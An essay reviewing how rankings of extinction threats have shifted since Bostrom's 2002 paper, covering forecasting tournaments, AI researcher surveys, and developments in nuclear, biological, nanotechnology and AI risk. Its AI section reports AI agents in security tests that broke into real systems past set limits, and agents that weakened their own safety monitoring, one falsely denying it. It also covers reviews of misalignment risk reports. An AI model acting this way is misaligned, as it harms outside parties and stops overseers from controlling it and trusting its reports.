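People who publish their own odds or fill in a conference questionnaire face no penalty for carelessness. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried to get better estimates through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another, and they could earn money for doing well.

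The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the forecasters, so for long-range questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Few people changed their minds despite months of argument.

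Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports a median extinction risk from AI of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, but less likely to cause a catastrophe killing a great many people (2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear war). The 2008 estimates showed the same pattern but were much higher overall.

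Participants also said how they would divide money and researchers' time among efforts to reduce these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share on nearly every question. The exception was when superforecasters divided an imaginary $50 billion, assuming nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, and gave most to nuclear risk.

The groups' estimates differed by the largest ratio on engineered pathogens. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that biological experts put the risk of extinction from them at 1%, while superforecasters put it at 0.01%. But only seven of those experts answered the final survey. The institute also kept this question out of the main tournament because it feared that detailed discussion would give someone harmful ideas, so nobody had to defend an answer.

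### AI researchers and the newest estimates

People who build AI might know more about it than forecasters do, though not necessarily about extinction. In an early attempt to ask them, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). The respondents expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence.

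The best-known figures come from the 2023 round of a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. One question was about the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

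A later round, from 2024, appears in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favour that policy for reasons unrelated to extinction.

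Some individual researchers now give much higher figures:

- CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports the estimate in its title, which followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns.
- The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no time limit.
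- Klainerman also cites a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, on the assumption that there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

These numbers make news because they are high, so they are a poor guide to what researchers typically think. They also don't compare AI with other risks, so the 2022 tournament and Ord's 2024 talk are more useful for a ranking, even though they are older.

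### How the order has changed

The table ranks only threats that Bostrom listed in 2002 and that at least one later exercise covered separately. AI is third rather than fourth in the first column because nobody in these exercises estimated the chance of a simulation shutdown.

| Threat | Bostrom 2002 | Conference 2008 | Ord 2020 | Superforecasters 2022 | Experts 2022 | Ord 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
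| Nanotechnology weapons | 1 | 1= (5%) | no entry | not asked | not asked | no entry |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 4 (1%) | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.074%) | 3 (0.55%) | 3, risk up |
| Superintelligent AI | 3 | 1= (5%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (0.38%) | 1 (3%) | 1, mixed |
| Engineered pathogen | 4 | 3 (2%) | 2 (3.3%) | 3 (0.01%) | 2 (1%) | 2, mixed |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5 | 5 (0.5%) | no entry | not asked | not asked | no entry |
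| Natural pandemic | 6 | 6 (0.05%) | 4 (0.01%) | 4 (0.0018%) | 4 (0.01%) | no separate update |

Specialists in each field rated their own subject, so the experts' column compares three groups of people as well as the threats. The 0.55% for nuclear war comes from a reader's comment on the institute's announcement. Williams writes that every group rated biological risks as less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, which doesn't fit the specialists' medians shown here. Because there were only seven biological experts, second and third place in the experts' column could easily be reversed.

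Nanotechnology's ranking has changed the most. It was Bostrom's leading bang in 2002 and joint first in 2008, and then it disappeared as a separate item, although nobody in these exercises had concluded that the risk was low. Estimates for AI may now include part of that risk. Some teams in the 2022 tournament mentioned nanobots as a way for AI to kill people. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research on what could kill everyone, gives atom-by-atom manufacturing a single sentence under unknown future technologies.

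Nuclear war has fallen below AI in every later column, and below engineered pathogens in all but the superforecasters'. According to the review, though, the philosopher David Thorstad considers Ord's figure for engineered pathogens too high.

Unforeseen threats may also deserve a higher place than seventh, where Bostrom ranked them among the bangs. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1%, but their estimates for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to less than 0.5%. These figures are medians, which needn't add up to the total, so the gap is only weak evidence. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies that don't yet exist are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction.

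### Who answered, and what they were asked

AI's lead could reflect who agrees to answer such questions. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, and the institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. Ord and Bostrom were colleagues at Oxford. Because these sources are far from independent, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be otherwise.

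The superforecasters' answers are the best evidence against this objection. Only 9% of them had been to such a meetup, and they thought extinction very unlikely, yet they also ranked AI first. Shared social circles may therefore explain much of the difference in the size of the estimates without explaining the ranking. But superforecasters are a small community too. Hadshar notes that they scored better than experts on reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may only mean that they had talked to each other a lot.

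Surveys of AI researchers reach well beyond this community but have a different problem, possible self-selection. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, pointed out that only 15% of those invited had responded, and suspected that unworried researchers had ignored the invitation. The reader acknowledged that the organisers had taken steps against this. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Self-selection can matter a great deal. At a 2026 public event at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a similar question was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median, though the wording and date also differed.

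The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that asking for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of a percentage lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. One of its employees replied that this probably affected the tournament less, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic answered that a much smaller effect could still transform the results. This is a good reason to distrust figures like 3% or 0.38%, but a weaker reason to distrust the ranking, because a format that lowers every estimate by a similar factor doesn't change their order.

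The estimates also covered different outcomes. Participants in the 2008 survey and the tournament estimated the risk of extinction, the AI researchers also estimated the risk of permanent disempowerment, and Ord estimated the risk of any permanent loss of humanity's potential. The broader definitions probably raise AI's ranking, because AI could take control and leave people alive. Nuclear war has no obvious equivalent, apart from a permanent collapse.

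Different time horizons explain little of the gap between Ord's estimate and the superforecasters'. Ord's estimate covers the century to about 2120, while the tournament's forecasts run to 2100. If his 10% for AI is spread evenly over the hundred years, about 8% falls before 2100, which is still about twenty times the superforecasters' figure.

### What the accuracy check can tell us

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while domain experts had given it 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and domain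 experts at 8.6%.

The check doesn't show that the experts are also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. People who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about 2100 than people who did badly.

Underestimating AI progress affects one step of the argument, how soon dangerous systems could arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the domain experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So even if both groups had expected rapid progress, a sixfold gap would have remained. The groups also disagree about whether such systems would aim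 to harm people and whether they could reach people in remote places, and a mathematics benchmark does little to answer either question.

Short-range scoring has a more basic limitation. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing will change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Applied to human extinction, the same rule would be correct every year until extinction occurred.

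One of the questions that resolve in 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

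## What has happened to the listed threats since 2002

The 2002 ranking can't be scored like a weather forecast, because humanity has not gone extinct and nobody would be left to record it if it had. Survival is weak evidence even about the overall level of risk. If Bostrom's 25% applied to a single century and was spread evenly across it, humanity would have had a 93% chance of surviving from 2002 to 2026. At a risk of 1% a century, the chance would have been 99.8%. These figures are so close that survival barely favours the lower risk, even before allowing for Bostrom's point that only survivors can ask the question.

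Events can still show which of the listed technologies arrived, in what order, and whether there were warning signs on the way.

### Nanotechnology

Nobody has built a general assembler, and none appears to be near. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists atom-by-atom manufacturing among technologies that people have theorised about but not developed. Chemists have made much simpler molecular machines with controllable moving parts, work that won three of them the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but none of these machines can copy itself.

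Bostrom ranked nanotechnology weapons first because he expected attack to be easier than defence. Nobody can check that yet, since neither the weapons nor the defences exist. He gave no date for the threat, but it has turned out to be further away than its top ranking might suggest.

By 2004, the accidental "gray goo" scenario had lost its best-known proponent, Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised both the term and the technology. In *Safe exponential manufacturing*, published that year, he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology doesn't need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. They wrote that a fixed factory about the size of a desktop appliance would be simpler and more efficient, and that its parts could not survive outside it, so someone would have to make gray goo deliberately. This supports Bostrom's decision to rank the accident well below deliberate misuse, but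 it gives no reason to worry less about misuse.

Bostrom also hoped that superintelligence would come before nanotechnology. AI has advanced greatly while molecular assemblers remain theoretical, so if both ever arrive, superintelligence will probably come first.

### Nuclear war

The world has far fewer nuclear weapons than in 2002. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Handler counted more than 36,800 warheads in eight nuclear states at the start of that year, but their total included spare plutonium cores. Kristensen and Kile gave a fairer baseline in the next year's edition. They estimated about 10,600 intact American warheads and 18,000 Russian ones, give or take several thousand, and the other states had roughly 1,200, for a total of nearly 30,000. By January 2026 the total had fallen to 12,187, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus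 on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

Bostrom worried that new arms races might produce arsenals larger than those of the Cold War. Nothing close to that has happened, but the long decline in warhead numbers may be ending. Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly, and new deployments are speeding up. China has gone from about 400 warheads to 620 and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. North Korea has become the ninth nuclear state, with perhaps 60 warheads. SIPRI also notes that in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both countries then took steps to avoid escalation.

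New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits while the two countries worked out a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November, Trump and Putin met President Xi in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks, but no negotiations on cutting weapons are under way.

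In 2002 Bostrom wrote that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war were not well known. Scientists have studied them a good deal since then but still disagree. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, modelled six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight and causes harvests to fail. They estimated that more than 5 billion people would starve after a war between the United States and Russia, and that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion.

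These figures assume that international food trade stops and that people adapt only a little. Rivers and colleagues (2024) assumed continued trade and rapid adaptation instead, and concluded that the world could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. Scientists also disagree about the soot. Those at the American nuclear weapons laboratories expect less of it to rise high enough to stay aloft for years. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that the two sides divide largely by employer, with university scientists predicting severe cooling and weapons scientists doubting it. He suspects that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, though he grants that the uncertainties they point to are real.

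Congress asked the US National Academies to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), included no new modelling and didn't settle the dispute. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step, from how many weapons each side fires to what burns, how high the smoke rises and how societies respond. It also found that many earlier studies had assumed exchanges of tens of thousands of warheads, more than any country now has. Its largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

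The highest of these estimates, 5 billion deaths, would still leave about 3 billion people alive, so it falls short of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much less able to cope with other threats. The research has done more to change expectations about smaller wars. Bostrom described a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as potentially terminal for the cities hit. If the 2022 estimate is roughly right, most of the deaths would occur in countries that took no part in the war.

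### Simulation shutdown

No event since 2002 bears on the third-ranked bang, the shutdown of a simulation we are living in. By hypothesis, life inside the simulation looks exactly as it would in an unsimulated world, so we cannot tell by observation which one we are in. A shutdown would leave no witnesses, so we would expect not to have seen one whether or not we are simulated. Cheaper computing makes it slightly easier to believe that somebody could run such simulations, but the case for this threat is still Bostrom's philosophical argument.

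### Engineered pathogens

The technology for making viruses advanced almost at once. In July 2002, four months after Bostrom's paper came out, scientists at Stony Brook University announced that they had made poliovirus from scratch, using its published genome and DNA ordered by mail. In 2005 American government scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially made DNA fragments. Bostrom had worried that somebody might alter smallpox as the Australian researchers had altered mousepox, and the horsepox work suggested that they wouldn't need to steal a smallpox sample first.

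Nobody has released anything like the virus Bostrom described, which would spread unnoticed for a long time before killing most of those infected. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that researchers still take this "stealth" scenario seriously, along with a "wildfire" scenario in which a fast-moving disease brings down food, water and power supplies. Both are more likely to cause the collapse of civilisation than extinction.

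AI could make the threat worse by guiding people who lack laboratory training. Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory with 153 novices. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a written quiz, because much of the difficulty of laboratory work is in doing it by hand. But the models dated from mid-2025 and are now well out of date. The trial also didn't test how much AI helps trained biologists, who may be the more dangerous users.

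### Mirror bacteria and "something unforeseen"

In December 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules of life can be left-handed or right-handed, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Predators might be unable to digest it, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species at once.

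A mirror bacterium would fit the title of the fifth entry on Bostrom's list, "genetically engineered biological agent", but that entry is about viruses designed to kill people. A mirror bacterium would endanger much of the biosphere even if its makers meant no harm, which makes it more like a biological version of gray goo. The 2002 list has a heading for it but doesn't describe this danger, so it is a fair, though imperfect, example of what the catch-all entry was for. The example is also encouraging, because scientists identified the problem before anyone had built the organism.

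### The lower-ranked bangs

**Physics disasters.** The Large Hadron Collider started operating in 2008 and has run at much higher energies than earlier accelerators without harming anyone. Cosmic rays have always produced higher-energy collisions than any machine, which remains the best reason not to worry.

**Natural disease.** The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2% of humanity. The influenza of 1918 killed 1–5%. If the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory, as some people believe, the pandemic belongs partly under another heading.

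**Asteroids.** In 2002 astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially dangerous objects, and Bostrom's figures implied about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century of an impact by a body more than 1 km across. Astronomers have now tracked 95% of near-Earth asteroids of that size, and ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. Of the listed bangs, this is the one people have most clearly made less likely.

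**Runaway warming.** The planet has kept warming but shows no sign of a Venus-like runaway. Climate scientists now estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause 2.5 to 4°C of warming. This is a narrower range than before, and it makes the most extreme outcomes less probable but doesn't rule them out.

### Artificial intelligence

In Bostrom's example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculating device. AI systems now solve mathematical problems on request, and no such disaster has followed. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems,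 mostly with a single prompt each.

That is some evidence against the simplest form of the worry. These systems are extremely good at mathematics, but they produce an answer and stop rather than pursuing the problem at the expense of everything else. However, Bostrom's example also assumed a machine powerful enough to take whatever it needed. No current system is that powerful, since today's models outperform people in some fields but fall well short of superintelligence.

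A milder version of the same failure has appeared in AI agents, which are models that use computers to carry out tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking and left its internet connection on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

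Anthropic found four more incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue, so confusion may partly explain the break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, though most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into a real system.

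OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). OpenAI then described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that one of the agents falsely denied doing so. By then, Painter had testified about AI agent incidents at a US Senate hearing entitled "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

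None of these incidents came anywhere near causing a global disaster. They matter because they show capable systems pursuing a narrow task past the limits people had set, which is the kind of error the 2002 entry described. No other threat near the top of the list has produced so many recent warning signs, although AI companies are also looking for them unusually hard.

Painter's organisation, METR, evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Its staff reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently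 ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

The hopeful reading of this record is that AI has gone from struggling with school mathematics to solving research problems, while its failures have stayed small enough for developers to find, publish and work on. If each new generation is only somewhat stronger than the last, developers may be able to keep doing this. The gloomier reading is that the models have been safe mostly because they were weak, and that this protection disappears as they improve.

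METR's findings fit the gloomier reading better, but they support only part of it. If the low risk were due mainly to good training or strong safeguards, there would be some reason to expect the next model to be safe too. Limited ability gives no such reason, so the July result leaves open whether a stronger model would be dangerous.

The hopeful reading also depends on progress being gradual enough for people to notice problems in time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models get larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined whether AI might speed up AI research. It again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but said they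 might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Uploads and owners

Two of the shrieks in the 2002 paper rest on assumptions that can be partly checked against events. The top-ranked one assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI, which now looks very unlikely. In 2024 an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is far from a working mind. The runaway self-improvement that Bostrom feared from an upload is now a concern about AI, which is why METR was examining automated research.

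Bostrom's exception for uploading in his advice on timing also matters less now, because neither uploading nor nanotechnology is close enough to offer a choice.

The third shriek, in which a few people control the first superintelligence, is most plausible if the superintelligence arrives suddenly and gives its owners a decisive lead. So far no company has such a lead, and several are within months of each other, which would make it harder for a single group to take over. But a lead of a few months could become much larger if AI began to accelerate its own development.

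Still, few people control the strongest systems, and outsiders depend on their cooperation. Anthropic's risk report covers a model that the company had not released, and the company could have vetoed METR's October review, though it didn't. The incidents with today's agents suggest that the owners can't yet count on being able to give a superintelligence the goals they want. This makes this shriek somewhat less likely and the one caused by faulty goals somewhat more likely.

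| Threat | 2002 rank | What has arrived by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | Bang 1 | Simple molecular machines, but no general assembler |
| Nuclear war | Bang 2 | Fewer than half as many warheads, a ninth nuclear state, no treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals |
| Simulation shutdown | Bang 3 | Nothing that could count as evidence |
| Badly programmed superintelligence | Bang 4 | AI that solves research problems in mathematics, and agents that sometimes exceed their instructions; no superintelligence |
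| Engineered pathogen | Bang 5 | Whole viruses made from ordered DNA, but no doomsday virus |
| Gray goo | Bang 6 | No self-copying nanomachines |
| Something unforeseen | Bang 7 | A warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made |
| Physics disasters | Bang 8 | More powerful accelerators, with no harm done |
| Natural disease | Bang 9 | COVID-19 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | Bang 10 | A nearly complete survey of large near-Earth asteroids and a successful deflection test |
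| Runaway warming | Bang 11 | Continued warming, with no sign of a runaway |
| Takeover by an upload | Shriek 1 | A map of a fruit fly's brain, but no human upload |
| Flawed superintelligence | Shriek 2 | The same as for bang 4 |
| Repressive global regime | Shriek 3 | A few companies with the strongest AI, none of them far ahead |
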